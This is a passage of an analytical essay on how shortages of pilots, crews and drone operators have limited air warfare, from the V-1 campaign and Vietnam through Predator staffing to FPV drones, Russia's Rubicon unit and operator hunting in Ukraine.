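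| Japanese carriers, late 1943 to early 1944 | Trained air groups | New carriers with no qualified crews to fly from them |
| Japanese navy, October 1944 | Serviceable aircraft | 473 usable fighters for 731 operational pilots |

Some rows are more certain than others. The limit on Germany's air force shifted gradually from aircraft to pilots in 1944, and the Japanese navy in October 1944 lacked skilled pilots as well as usable fighters. The fuel row is the clearest, because in January 1945 Germany virtually stopped building every type of aircraft except jets when it had no petrol to fly the others.

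The table omits the Soviet air force because the evidence does not single out one input. The force lost about 43,000 aircraft in combat between 1941 and 1945, according to figures Sabin takes from the historian Evan Mawdsley, yet it grew to more than 13,000 aircraft at the front by June 1944. Soviet factories built about 40,000 aircraft that year, and the training schools kept sending inexperienced pilots to fly them. Sabin calls it the clearest case of an air war won "in the factories and training schools".

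The claim that air forces run out of pilots before aircraft therefore holds only in a narrower form. In several of the war's most intense campaigns, including the Battle of Britain and the fighting over Germany and France in mid-1944, an air force had more fighters than men fit to fly them in combat. These shortages lasted months rather than years, and neither Germany nor Japan lost its air war through a lack of pilots alone. In 1944 both could still find plenty of men to fly, but they no longer had the instructors, fuel or time to make them combat-ready.

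## 1944 to 2021: costly jets, fear of losing crews, and the first uncrewed aircraft

### The V-1 against London

By June 1944, the Luftwaffe had lost most of the fighter pilots it had at the start of the year. That month it began a bombing campaign that needed almost no pilots, using the V-1, a small uncrewed jet aircraft with a warhead of about 850 kilograms. An autopilot kept the V-1 on course, and a small propeller in the nose measured the distance flown and triggered the final dive. Ground crews launched most V-1s from ramps in northern France, about 200 kilometres from London.

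Germany launched 10,386 V-1s at Britain over 291 days, according to Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*. British fighters, guns and balloons destroyed 38% of them in flight, and 23% hit London. Most of the rest failed before they became a threat. At a loss rate of 38% per sortie, fewer than one bomber crew in ten would complete five sorties, so a crewed force would have had to stop within days. Germany could continue for nine months because each V-1 would be destroyed on its only flight anyway.

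The British official history has a table, *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, that puts the launches slightly higher, at 10,492, and divides them by period:

| Period | V-1s launched | Destroyed, as a share of those the defenders observed | Reached London, as a share of launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 42% | 29% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 59% | 23% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 63% | 6% |
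| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 275 | 73% | 5% |

The V-1 flew straight and could not dodge, so it was an easy target for anyone who could aim quickly enough. Even so, more than half of those that crossed the coast in June reached London, according to a despatch by the air defence commander, Roderick Hill, in The Gazette, Britain's official journal. The guns stood inland, where trees and buildings blocked the gunners' view and British fighters often got in the way.

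In mid-July Hill moved almost 1,000 guns and 23,000 people to the coast and kept the fighters out of the guns' zone. The gunners also received better American radar and proximity-fuzed shells, which explode near a target. According to Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, the guns had been destroying about 10% of the V-1s they engaged, and seven weeks later they were destroying 74%. Bomber crews who survived such fire would have brought back ideas for avoiding it, but no V-1s returned, so the Germans probably learned little about why they were losing so many.

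The number of launch ramps within range limited the V-1 attack on London, not the supply of missiles. Germany built 32,750 V-1s and launched about 22,500, more than half of them at targets on the Continent. In late July and August, the Germans launched about 90 a day at Britain. After Allied armies overran the ramps in northern France, the rate fell to about 10 a day, all launched from bombers over the North Sea. This put aircrews at risk again, and the defenders never saw nearly half of these missiles.

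Half of the V-1s that hit London landed within 12.5 kilometres of Tower Bridge, the probable aiming point. That half made up only about 12% of all the V-1s launched. About three fell on each square kilometre of inner London in nine months, so the weapon could do great harm to a large city but would rarely have hit a particular factory.

V-1s killed 6,184 people in Britain, by Alexander's figures. Those that struck London carried about 2,050 tonnes of warheads in total, less than Bomber Command dropped on Hamburg in a single night in July 1943. That seems a small result for the V-1 and V-2 programmes, which by the American estimate took as much industrial effort as 24,000 fighters, but the much more complicated V-2 rocket probably accounted for most of that effort. The V-1 also needed little of Germany's scarce fuel. All the V-1s launched at Britain carried about 7,300 tonnes of fuel, equal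 to 4% of the aviation petrol that Germany's synthetic plants made in April 1944 alone.

The Allies also lost trained crews in the campaign, even though the V-weapons carried none. Time's *World Battlefronts, Battle of England, The Score for Robots* gives British figures of 2,900 airmen and 450 aircraft lost in 18 months of attacks on the V-weapon sites.

### Aircraft that no factory could replace

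After 1945 air forces bought far fewer aircraft at far higher prices. A B-17 bomber cost about $240,000 during the war. The B-21, the newest American bomber, costs about $700 million, according to the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* (2026). Even after inflation, that is well over a hundred times the price of a B-17. The US Air Force had 158 bombers in 2026, whereas the Eighth Air Force alone had 2,123 ready to fly in June 1944. Britain retired the last of its "V" bombers in 1984, and France gave up its bombers in 1996.

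The essay argues that crewed bombers no longer make sense. It contrasts a B-21 dropping a $25,000 bomb on a defended target with a $1.5 million missile that an ordinary aircraft can launch from 500 miles away. Which option is cheaper depends on how long the bomber lasts. Each bomb saves about $1.475 million compared with a missile, so the bomber pays for itself after about 475 bombs, or 30 sorties if it carries 16 bombs each time, a number chosen for illustration. Leaving aside fuel, bases and crews, the bomber is therefore cheaper only if its loss rate is below about 3% per sortie. A more expensive bomber would need a lower loss rate to break even.

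Manufacturers also stopped building many types of aircraft years before they went to war. Boeing delivered the last B-52 bomber in 1962, and the last F-105 fighter-bomber left its factory before the regular bombing of North Vietnam began in March 1965. In the replacement model, the factory term for such an aircraft is zero, so even a low loss rate eventually uses up the fleet.

### Vietnam and the price of a prisoner

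The US Air Force flew about 5.25 million sorties in Southeast Asia and lost some 2,250 aircraft, a rate of 0.04% per sortie. The risk over North Vietnam was higher than this average. The F-105 flew many of the early strikes there, and the Air Force lost about 380 of the 833 built.

A fighter pilot's tour was 100 missions over North Vietnam. At a loss rate of 0.5% per sortie, a tenth of the rate bomber commands suffered in 1943, 39% of pilots would go down before completing a tour. The Air Force avoided forcing pilots to fly a second tour until others had served a first, so it retrained bomber and transport pilots to fly fighters. This shared the danger more fairly, but it sent less experienced fighter pilots into combat while those with combat experience flew elsewhere.

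Air-to-air training had suffered too. In the foreword to Cooling's *Case Studies in the Achievement of Air Superiority* (1994), the US Air Force historian Richard Hallion describes a belief after 1945 that missiles would end combat between fighters. The Vietnam War disproved it. The US Navy opened an air combat school in 1969, and in 1972 its pilots shot down about twelve enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with two to four earlier in the war. The Air Force made no comparable change at the time, and its ratio stayed at about two. The improvement suggests that the school helped, though the Navy's 1972 record rests on only about two dozen victories.

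The United States could train enough pilots to replace its losses, but it found their capture much harder to bear. North Vietnam held hundreds of American airmen, and their release became one of Washington's main conditions for peace. Most of the 591 Americans who came home from captivity in early 1973 were airmen. Commanders also accepted great risks to prevent a capture. In April 1972, eleven men died trying to rescue one navigator, Iceal Hambleton, who had come down among North Vietnamese troops. This was a very poor way to conserve aircrew, but every crew that flew afterwards knew that others would come for them.

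In December 1972, with the peace talks stalled, President Richard Nixon sent B-52s against Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. They flew 729 sorties over eleven nights and lost 15 aircraft, a loss rate of 2.1% per sortie. On the third night, missiles brought down six of about 100 bombers, partly because successive waves flew the same routes. Commanders then changed the routes and timing.

A loss rate of 6% was about what Bomber Command had suffered over Berlin in January 1944. But Bomber Command had been receiving around 270 new aircraft a month, while the United States could not replace a single B-52. Of the 92 men aboard the 15 lost bombers, rescuers recovered 26, the North Vietnamese captured 33, and the other 33 died or went missing. The bombing was meant to speed up a settlement, but each night of it risked giving the North Vietnamese more prisoners to bargain with.

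### The Lightning Bug

The United States had already begun flying reconnaissance aircraft without a pilot who could be captured. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. In October 1962 a missile over Cuba killed another U-2 pilot, Rudolf Anderson. By then, the Air Force had hired the Ryan company to fit cameras to a jet-powered target drone, and the result became known as the Lightning Bug. China shot one down in November 1964 and could display the wreckage, but it had no pilot to put on trial.

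A DC-130 transport aircraft carried the drone under its wing and released it outside the defended area. The drone flew a programmed route, and an operator in the transport could correct its course while the radio link lasted. When the drone returned, it opened a parachute, and a helicopter caught it in mid-air. Technicians then removed and developed the film, so commanders saw the pictures hours after the flight.

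Between August 1964 and April 1975 the Air Force flew 3,435 of these sorties and lost about 550 drones, a loss rate of 16% per sortie. At that rate more than four in five crews would have been lost within ten sorties, and no air force would have asked people to fly such missions. The average drone lasted six flights, but one, nicknamed Tom Cat, flew 68. If every flight had carried a 16% risk, the chance of a drone lasting that long would have been about one in 100,000, and Ryan built only about a thousand. Some missions must therefore have been much safer than others.

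The drone flights averaged fewer than one a day. Each needed a launch aircraft and a recovery helicopter, both of which still carried crews, and people to plan the route. The Air Force wound the programme down after the war, when it had less money and expected to fight in Europe against much stronger defences.

### 1973: borrowed aircraft

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and their missiles and guns shot down many Israeli aircraft. In less than three weeks, Israel lost about 100 combat aircraft, roughly a quarter of its total. No Israeli or American factory could have built replacements that quickly.

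The United States did so from its own stocks. American transports flew in more than 22,000 tons of weapons and supplies. American pilots also flew in about 40 F-4 Phantoms and several dozen A-4 Skyhawks, some straight from American squadrons, and handed them to Israeli crews. A country with a rich ally could now replace lost aircraft from the ally's existing fleet instead of relying on new production.

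The arrangement worked because Israel still had crews who knew these types. Pilots were harder to borrow than aircraft. Egypt was short of pilots, partly because Soviets had flown some of its MiG-21 fighters until it sent them home in 1972. About 20 North Koreans came to help, far fewer than the Poles and Czechoslovaks who had joined RAF squadrons in 1940.

### Kosovo and the altitude floor

In the spring of 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. NATO flew about 38,000 sorties and lost two crewed aircraft to enemy fire, one for every 19,000 sorties. Rescuers brought both pilots back.

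NATO limited its losses by suppressing Yugoslav radars and, for much of the campaign, keeping most aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of light guns and shoulder-fired missiles. From that height, pilots could hit a bridge with a guided bomb but could not easily tell a military truck from a tractor. On 14 April, American pilots bombed a column of refugees near Djakovica and killed about 70 people. NATO then allowed some crews to fly lower to identify targets.

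The floor protected crews but made fewer sorties effective. It also made weather a bigger obstacle, because pilots above the clouds could not aim laser-guided bombs through them, and clouds covered over half the sky more than 70% of the time. Allied governments' reluctance to approve targets slowed the campaign further. NATO had enough pilots and aircraft throughout to fly more sorties than it could use well, as long as it was willing to wait.

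Commanders sent drones lower than they were willing to send crews, to look for vehicles under the cloud. NATO lost more than 20 of the drones, including several Predators.

### How a Predator patrol works

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven American drone that could stay in the air for about a day. It flew its first operations over the Balkans in 1995 and carried missiles from 2001. The larger, faster Reaper later replaced it. The US Air Force measures its use of both in patrols. One patrol keeps a drone available over an area around the clock, using several aircraft in turn.

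Local and remote crews take turns flying the aircraft. A small crew at an airfield in the region controls the takeoff over a direct radio link. Once the aircraft is clear of the airfield, they hand it to a pilot and a sensor operator in the United States, who work side by side in a ground station. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the sensor operator points the cameras and the laser that guides the weapons. Their commands travel by cable and satellite, with a delay of a second or more. This matters little in level flight but makes landing by hand dangerous, so the remote crew gives the aircraft back to the local crew for landing. During the flight, analysts at other bases watch the video and report anything of interest to the crew and to troops on the ground.

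GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, lists the advantages of this arrangement. Fewer people have to go overseas, supplying the force is simpler, and crews at one base can fly missions in several regions. It does not need few people in total. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives these numbers for one patrol lasting 24 hours:

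| Group | Pilots | Sensor operators | Maintenance | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery, near the target area | 4 | 4 | 55 | 0 | 63 |
| Remote crew in the ground control centre | 10 | 10 | 8 | 26 | 54 |
| Analysts and their support | 0 | 0 | 14 | 81 | 95 |
| Whole patrol | 14 | 14 | 77 | 107 | 212 |

Other counts are lower, mainly because of differences in how the analysts are counted. *Reaper drones accomplishing missions* gives about 50 people overseas and 30 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites an Air Force spokesman's figure of about 170 people for a patrol. The Global Hawk, a high-flying reconnaissance drone, took about 260 people, including about 160 imagery analysts.

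A patrol needs ten remote pilots because it runs 168 hours a week. Each pilot spends almost 17 hours a week at the controls, or about 870 hours a year, which leaves a little time for briefings, training, leave and illness. Air Force leaders said in 2015 that drone pilots were flying 900 to 1,100 hours a year, compared with 200 to 300 for fighter pilots. Drone crews spend most of their working day flying, while fighter pilots spend hours preparing for a short flight.

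### Why the Air Force ran short of drone pilots

Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted more video than the Air Force could supply. The Air Force flew five patrols in 2004 and 39 by December 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon*. *Predator Combat Air Patrols Double in One Year* (2008) reported that the 24th Predator patrol began on 1 May 2008, although the Pentagon had planned only 21 by 2010. By 2015 the total had reached 65.

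Air & Space Forces Magazine (2008) reported that the Air Force found the crews for this by cutting operational tests, calling up reservists, recalling former Predator crews and keeping current crews in their posts to help with training. The Air Force expected to keep up this pace only until early 2009, when the mobilisation of the Air National Guard, a part-time force, had to end. But demand kept rising, and *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2017 GAO audit by Farrell, Atkinson and colleagues, found that the number of drone pilots the Air Force required had more than quadrupled since 2008.

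The later GAO audit compared the number of posts that Congress had funded with the number of people in them:

| Active-duty Predator and Reaper crews | Funded posts | People assigned | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The number of pilots rose by 45% in four years, but posts increased almost as fast. At 14 pilots per patrol, the 60 patrols of late 2015 would have needed about 840 pilots. Reservists and contractors flew some of those patrols, but the active-duty force of 908 pilots still had few to spare for teaching, staff work or rest.

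Training was the hardest part to expand. A drone pilot needs about a year to become combat-ready, which is less time than a fighter pilot needs but long enough to slow any response. In 2015 the training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico had only 63% of their planned staff. GAO later found that the Air Force was still basing the number of instructors it needed on a 2009 course of 49 training days, although the course had grown to 83. It didn't have enough instructors even by the old calculation, so it temporarily shortened the course.

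An essay by two Air Force officers in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, cites a general who thought more recruits would not help because the Air Force was short of instructors, whom it kept using to fly missions. Dowding in 1940 and the Luftwaffe for most of its war had faced the same choice between using pilots in combat and using them to teach. In 2015 the Air Force got permission to cut its patrols from 65 to 60, partly to put more people into training. Congress ordered it to train enlisted pilots as well as officers, and the Air Force started with the Global Hawk, which already had more officer pilots than it needed.

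The Air Force lost drone pilots mainly to resignations and transfers. In *Dark Horizon*, Byrnes (2015), then an Air Force captain, surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators about why so many were leaving. Overwork accounted for only about a third of the causes. The others were contempt from other pilots and drone crews' feeling that nothing they did would improve matters. Launch crews who used their drones to defend a base under rocket fire received credit for "combat support", while crews in the aircraft overhead received credit for combat. The survey had no comparison group of other airmen, so it cannot show how unusual these complaints were.

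Drone crews also had no equivalent of a combat tour. They had been on a constant surge since 2007, driving to work in Nevada to fight in Afghanistan, without the break that follows an overseas deployment. In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy of giving whole units time away from combat, but it did not expect to have enough people to apply the policy fully until 2024.

Another possibility was to reduce the pilots' work. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, warned that existing ways of staffing drones could not support further growth. Norton proposed that civilians fly the launches, landings and long transits so that military crews could concentrate on combat. Having each pilot look after several drones would help more. With four drones per pilot, a patrol would need 2.5 remote pilots instead of ten. While the supply of pilots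 limited the number of patrols, that could have allowed many more. But it would have removed only 7 or 8 of the 212 people in The Guardian's count. More patrols would soon have required more analysts and mechanics than the Air Force had, unless software could also monitor the video.

### Nagorno-Karabakh and the dispute over a drone revolution

Predators and Reapers had mostly flown where the enemy could not shoot them down. In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan used drones against Armenian forces that had tanks, artillery and air defences. The two sides fought for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the Caucasus, and Azerbaijan regained much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. Its main armed drone was the Turkish TB2, a propeller aircraft that is smaller than a Predator and carries light guided bombs. It also used Israeli one-way attack drones.

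Azerbaijan published video of the strikes almost daily, and analysts who studied such images counted more than 200 Armenian tanks destroyed or captured. Many observers concluded that cheap drones had changed war. The *Washington Post* reported that the drones had "owned the battlefield" and shown the future of warfare. A small country seemed to have bought an effective air force without spending decades training pilots.

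Antonio Calcara and colleagues replied in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022), rejecting the common claims that drones favour the attacker, let weak countries match strong ones and make close combat unnecessary. In their account, air war is a contest between hiding and finding. An aircraft survives if it avoids detection or if other forces first jam, deceive or destroy the defences, and removing the pilot does not change this. Drones like the TB2 are slow, good radar can find them, and an enemy can jam the radio links they depend on. The drones succeeded against Armenia largely because its air defences, mostly old Soviet systems designed against larger and faster aircraft, could not find them in time.

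The fighting on the ground supports much of this reply. Azerbaijan's infantry took the decisive hill town of Shusha on foot. Azerbaijan won the war but lost about 2,900 soldiers, even with aircrews removed from danger.

Even if drones do not revolutionise air war, they can still remove the limit that pilot losses set. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to fly without pilots and sent them over Armenian positions to make the air defences reveal themselves. It lost about a dozen, on missions that few commanders would have ordered with crews aboard. In western Libya in 2019 and 2020, forces using the TB2 faced more modern Russian-built defences and lost at least a dozen drones, but Turkey sent replacements and the campaign continued.

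## Small drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026: skilled operators become the scarce resource

In Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, armies could keep losing drones because the aircraft carried no crew. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both sides also kept losing drones, but far cheaper ones. Their most common strike weapon became the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that a person steers through its camera, usually into the target. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that a radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350 and attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to small armed drones.

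The operator of an FPV drone usually works with two or three colleagues from a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the front. After losing a drone, they can launch another within minutes if they have a spare. The war is therefore a test of whether an army can still run short of operators when it no longer loses pilots in the air.

### More drones than people to fly them

Ukraine expected to build more than five million drones in 2026, or about 14,000 a day, according to a July report (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). That total covers every type, but most are probably FPVs, since the defence ministry had planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025.

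Russian output is harder to determine. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that about 4,000 FPVs a day were going to the troops. By the end of that summer, one of Russia's six groups of forces had limited its own use to 4,000 a day, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), so Russian supply had probably grown. The limit also suggests that this group's crews could have flown more drones than they received, and that operators were therefore not the scarce resource everywhere.

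Russia's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to have 165,000 a year later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that the plan needed 68,000 new contract soldiers and 10,000 transfers, while Russia was missing its monthly recruiting quotas. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian drive to recruit students had reached only 16% of its target in four months. Many educated young Russians feared that the army would send them into infantry assaults instead.

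Ukraine has a branch of the same name. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, said that it made up 2.5% of the army and needed to reach 5% to cover the whole front, according to The Public's *For the fifth month running, Russian casualties have outnumbered reinforcements* (2026). In early 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky put the armed forces at 880,000 people, so 2.5% would be about 22,000. Many other operators serve in ordinary brigades.

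Training an operator takes much less time than training a pilot. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit known for heavy drones that drop bombs and return, runs a one-month course, which its trainer describes in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026). Recruits begin with theory and practice flights, take an exam and then fly combat missions beside an instructor. They also learn to use radios, satellite terminals and generators. In Gosselin-Malo's *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (2025), a member of Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit, said a complete newcomer needed at least three months to reach beginner level, partly because FPV operators have to repair their own equipment. That minimum is a quarter of the year a Reaper pilot needs.

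Short courses did not end the shortage. Typhoon lacked pilots and, even more, motivated recruits. Skills also go out of date quickly. Lasar's Group began with one type of aircraft and one communication system, and by 2026 it had four or five types with different systems. Its trainer prefers motivated beginners to veterans who have flown one aircraft along one route for two years and struggle with anything else. His instructors teach for a month, then spend two months in combat and take their pupils with them. The Luftwaffe and the Japanese navy, by contrast, kept their best flyers at the front until too few were left to teach.

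### Hunting the operators

A drone pilot the enemy can find is a better target than a drone worth a few hundred dollars. One Ukrainian operator told Semafor that drones, unlike their pilots, were easy to replace (*Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots*, 2025).

Russia founded the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies in August 2024. Rubicon develops and tests drones, trains instructors and sends combat detachments to the most important parts of the front. In early 2025 a detachment had 149 posts, and by 2026 it had 474. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the larger detachment has 30 crews for FPV quadcopters, 16 for fixed-wing FPVs and 16 for reconnaissance, and half of the reconnaissance crews also carry strike drones. These 62 crews fill about 245 of the 474 posts. The rest of the detachment handles command, supply and repairs, or counters Ukrainian drones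 with radar, jammers and equipment that locates radio signals.

Rubicon attacks Ukrainian drone operators and the equipment and supplies they depend on. It tracks radio signals to find drones and their operators. Some of its crews hit the vehicles that supply operators, while others bring down reconnaissance and heavy bomber drones. Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* describes strikes on antennas and Starlink terminals, which can leave an unhurt operator unable to fly. LostArmour, a pro-Russian group that catalogues strikes, found that by September 2025 more than a quarter of Rubicon's strikes had hit drones and another 15% had hit radar, communications and jamming equipment.

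The most severe reported losses appear in RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*, in which the analyst Rob Lee said that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week in one location. He did not say how many died. The Russian unit, Rubicon, published video of 31 strikes in January 2025 and 2,246 in November, though it chooses which strikes to publish. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, quotes the analyst Michael Kofman as saying that Rubicon is a leading problem for Ukrainian operators partly because it trains other Russian units.

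Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, out of an authorised 9,000, by lowering its standards and taking crews from ordinary brigades. About 1,150 of its people worked in headquarters, research, training and support, which left fewer than 3,900 for its 17 combat detachments. The detachments needed more than 8,000 to be at full strength, so on average they were probably less than half full. Ukraine had also weakened its ordinary brigades, at least for a time, by taking their best crews for elite drone units.

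Ukraine also hunts Russian operators. A bonus scheme gives its units points for destroying Russian drone crews. One drone regiment said it destroyed 130 of these crews' shelters in October 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Achilles Regiment posts video of Russians being wiped out* (2025). In April 2026 Ukrainian special forces burned a Rubicon supply base near Mariupol. This was at least their third strike on the centre's facilities that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026).

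The largest known effort against Rubicon was part of Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near the town of Lyman that lasted from late spring to autumn 2026. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, says the corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. In Vivaldi, it became the target*). In September, the corps said it had killed experienced operators and destroyed depots and launch points, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal (2026). It said Russian commanders had then moved the Rubicon unit to another sector to save what was left.

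In NV's *Biletskyi details Vivaldi gains, signals more Ukrainian successes may follow* (2026), Biletskyi says his corps attacked even though the Russians had far more drones. If his account is right, killing operators can partly make up for having fewer aircraft. But the account comes from the winning side, and the corps' September statement gave no number of operators killed. Rubicon also kept fighting elsewhere. On 4 December, Kulish's *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (2026) quoted an air defence officer who linked a surge of FPV attacks on the city of Kharkiv to the unit's arrival at the nearby border.

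### How this differs from killing pilots

A loss of 70% in a week far exceeds the 25% of pilots the German fighter force lost in its worst month of spring 1944, though one German unit lost nearly half its pilots in three days. Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes operator losses for its whole force, so no one can calculate a comparable average for this war.

A brigade cannot quickly replace losses on that scale, even with short training courses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade has 60 operators, loses 10% of them a month and receives six replacements a month. If it loses 42 in a single bad week and then returns to its usual rates of loss and replacement, it will have only 38 operators six months later.

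A drone operator faces much of his danger while travelling to his position and staying there, whereas a fighter pilot faced most of his in the air. By 2026 drones threatened movement up to 25 kilometres from the front, according to *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis. Many FPV crews work inside that zone.

An operator's risk therefore depends more on days at the front than on flights, although frequent flights give the enemy more signals to trace. An operator with a 1% risk each day lasts 100 days on average, which is enough for 500 flights at five a day or 1,000 at ten. Anything that lets one operator fly more drones in a day can therefore raise the total number of flights permanently, whereas in the model for crewed aircraft, flying pilots more often added sorties only for a while.

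Remote control also lets the pilot stay well behind the front, although someone still has to arm and launch the drone closer to it. Lasar's Group first launched a bomber under remote control in May 2022, and its bombers can now fly up to 65 kilometres one way.

### Expert and average crews

In April 2026 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces hit 10,581 Russian soldiers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces lose more personnel than they recruit for fifth month* (2026). This was 31% of all the soldiers hit by Ukrainian drones, though the branch has only one-fortieth of the army's people. The comparison exaggerates their skill, because most of the army does not fly drones. If drone crews in other units made up 10% of the army, an assumption for illustration, the branch would have made about 1.8 times as many hits per person as those crews. If they made up 5.5%, the rates would be equal.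 Ukraine also sends these units to the most important parts of the front, where they may find more targets.

Hit rates are a more direct measure. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. So at most 20% to 40% hit. If skill explained the whole range, an expert would need half as many flights per hit as a weak operator.

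Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who served in a Ukrainian FPV team, wrote in June 2025 that 43% of its flights had hit their target. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when missions that the team refused because of weather, faults or jamming were included.

Ukrainian cost figures suggest a similar hit rate. The Public puts the cost of drones at $882 per confirmed hit on Russian personnel, enough to buy two and a half of the cheapest FPVs. If the branch used only those, its hit rate would be about 40%, but it also uses more expensive drones and reusable bombers.

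### Why FPVs miss

A fault may bring an FPV drone down soon after launch. After that, the flight depends on two radio links, one carrying the operator's commands to the drone and the other carrying the picture back. A jammer interferes by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Typhoon's trainer described pilots losing control ten minutes into a flight. After such a loss, his unit compares the frequency, height and route with those of earlier losses, looks for gaps in the Russian jamming and tells its pilots which frequencies still work.

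Terrain can also break the link. Radio works best along a clear path, but a drone diving at a vehicle drops behind trees, buildings or a ridge, so the operator often loses the picture in the last seconds. Many vehicles also carry jammers, which are strongest at close range. The operator may therefore have a poor image just as he has to hit a small, possibly moving target. Even if the drone hits, its warhead may not explode.

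Because every stage has to succeed, the chances multiply. The table uses invented figures to show how this works:

| | Drone works | Link holds | Drone strikes target | Warhead explodes | Overall hit rate | Flights per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average operator, radio | 90% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 28% | 3.5 |
| Expert, radio | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Average operator, cable | 90% | 95% | 70% | 90% | 54% | 1.9 |
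| Average operator, terminal guidance | 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 55% | 1.8 |

An expert does better partly by choosing a route and height that keep the radio link working. With these figures, an average operator with either remedy hits more often than an expert flying by radio, so a better drone can partly make up for a shortage of skilled operators.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so neither jammers nor hills can block the connection. The operator also sends no radio control signal for the enemy to trace. The drone can still fail because of weather, faults or poor aim, and the cable can snag or break.

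Lasar's Group has switched all its FPVs to cable. Its trainer told LB.ua in May 2026 that a radio-controlled FPV hits on the third or fourth attempt, while one with a cable is "guaranteed" to hit on the first. The figure for radio-controlled FPVs is close to the other units' reports. FPVs with a cable surely miss sometimes, but the trainer's claim suggests a large improvement. The trainer also points out that a target may drive away while the crew prepares another attempt.

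Whether cable is the cheaper choice, as he thought, depends on the price of the spool. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300, but by mid-2026 it cost about $2,500. That raised the price of a $350 drone with a cable from about $650 to $2,850. A hit by radio takes three or four $350 drones, or $1,050 to $1,400, so a hit by cable now costs at least twice as much at this length, though shorter cables cost less. The cable still saves the operator two or three flights per hit, so it may be worth buying for an army that is shorter of operators than of money.

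Even buyers with money may not be able to get the cable, however. Both sides import most of it from China, and the trainer said that demand far exceeded what Chinese factories could make. The shortage hurts Russia more because it relies more heavily on cable-controlled drones. Because a crash ruins the spool, pupils start on radio-controlled drones, which they can repair.

### Terminal guidance

To use terminal guidance, the operator marks the target on the screen, and the software then tracks it in the camera's picture. This helps most in the final seconds, when the link is weakest and aiming is hardest. It cannot help if the link fails before the operator has found a target to mark.

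The largest claims come from developers. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which makes such systems, says in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, published in August 2026, that they make a radio-controlled drone two to four times as effective. A crew that hits with 20% of its flights could in principle improve fourfold, but one that hits with 43% could not, because its hit rate would exceed 100%. A doubling is plausible for many crews, and it would help an army short of operators as much as doubling their number.

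More advanced software would also find the target. Andrii Chulyk, head of the drone software company Sine Engineering, estimated that an FPV able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost between $2,000 and $3,000. A piloted night FPV with terminal guidance costs about $700. Chulyk's company argues that one automated FPV can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. To save money, it would have to replace at least six $350 drones if it cost $2,000, or nine if it cost $3,000.

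### One operator, five bombers

Fiber-optic cables and terminal guidance increase the share of flights that hit their targets. Operators can also fly more missions if each controls more drones at once, which is easiest when most of the flight is spent travelling to the target.

A heavy bomber drone may fly 35 to 60 kilometres to its target, which takes more than 25 minutes each way, and a mass raid used to need a pilot for every drone. Lasar's Group now uses software that flies the planned routes, so one pilot can run up to five bombers. The pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its attack. If each connection lasts five minutes, five attacks take 25 minutes of the pilot's time during a round trip of about 55 minutes. The group has to stagger the launches so that two bombers do not need the pilot at once.

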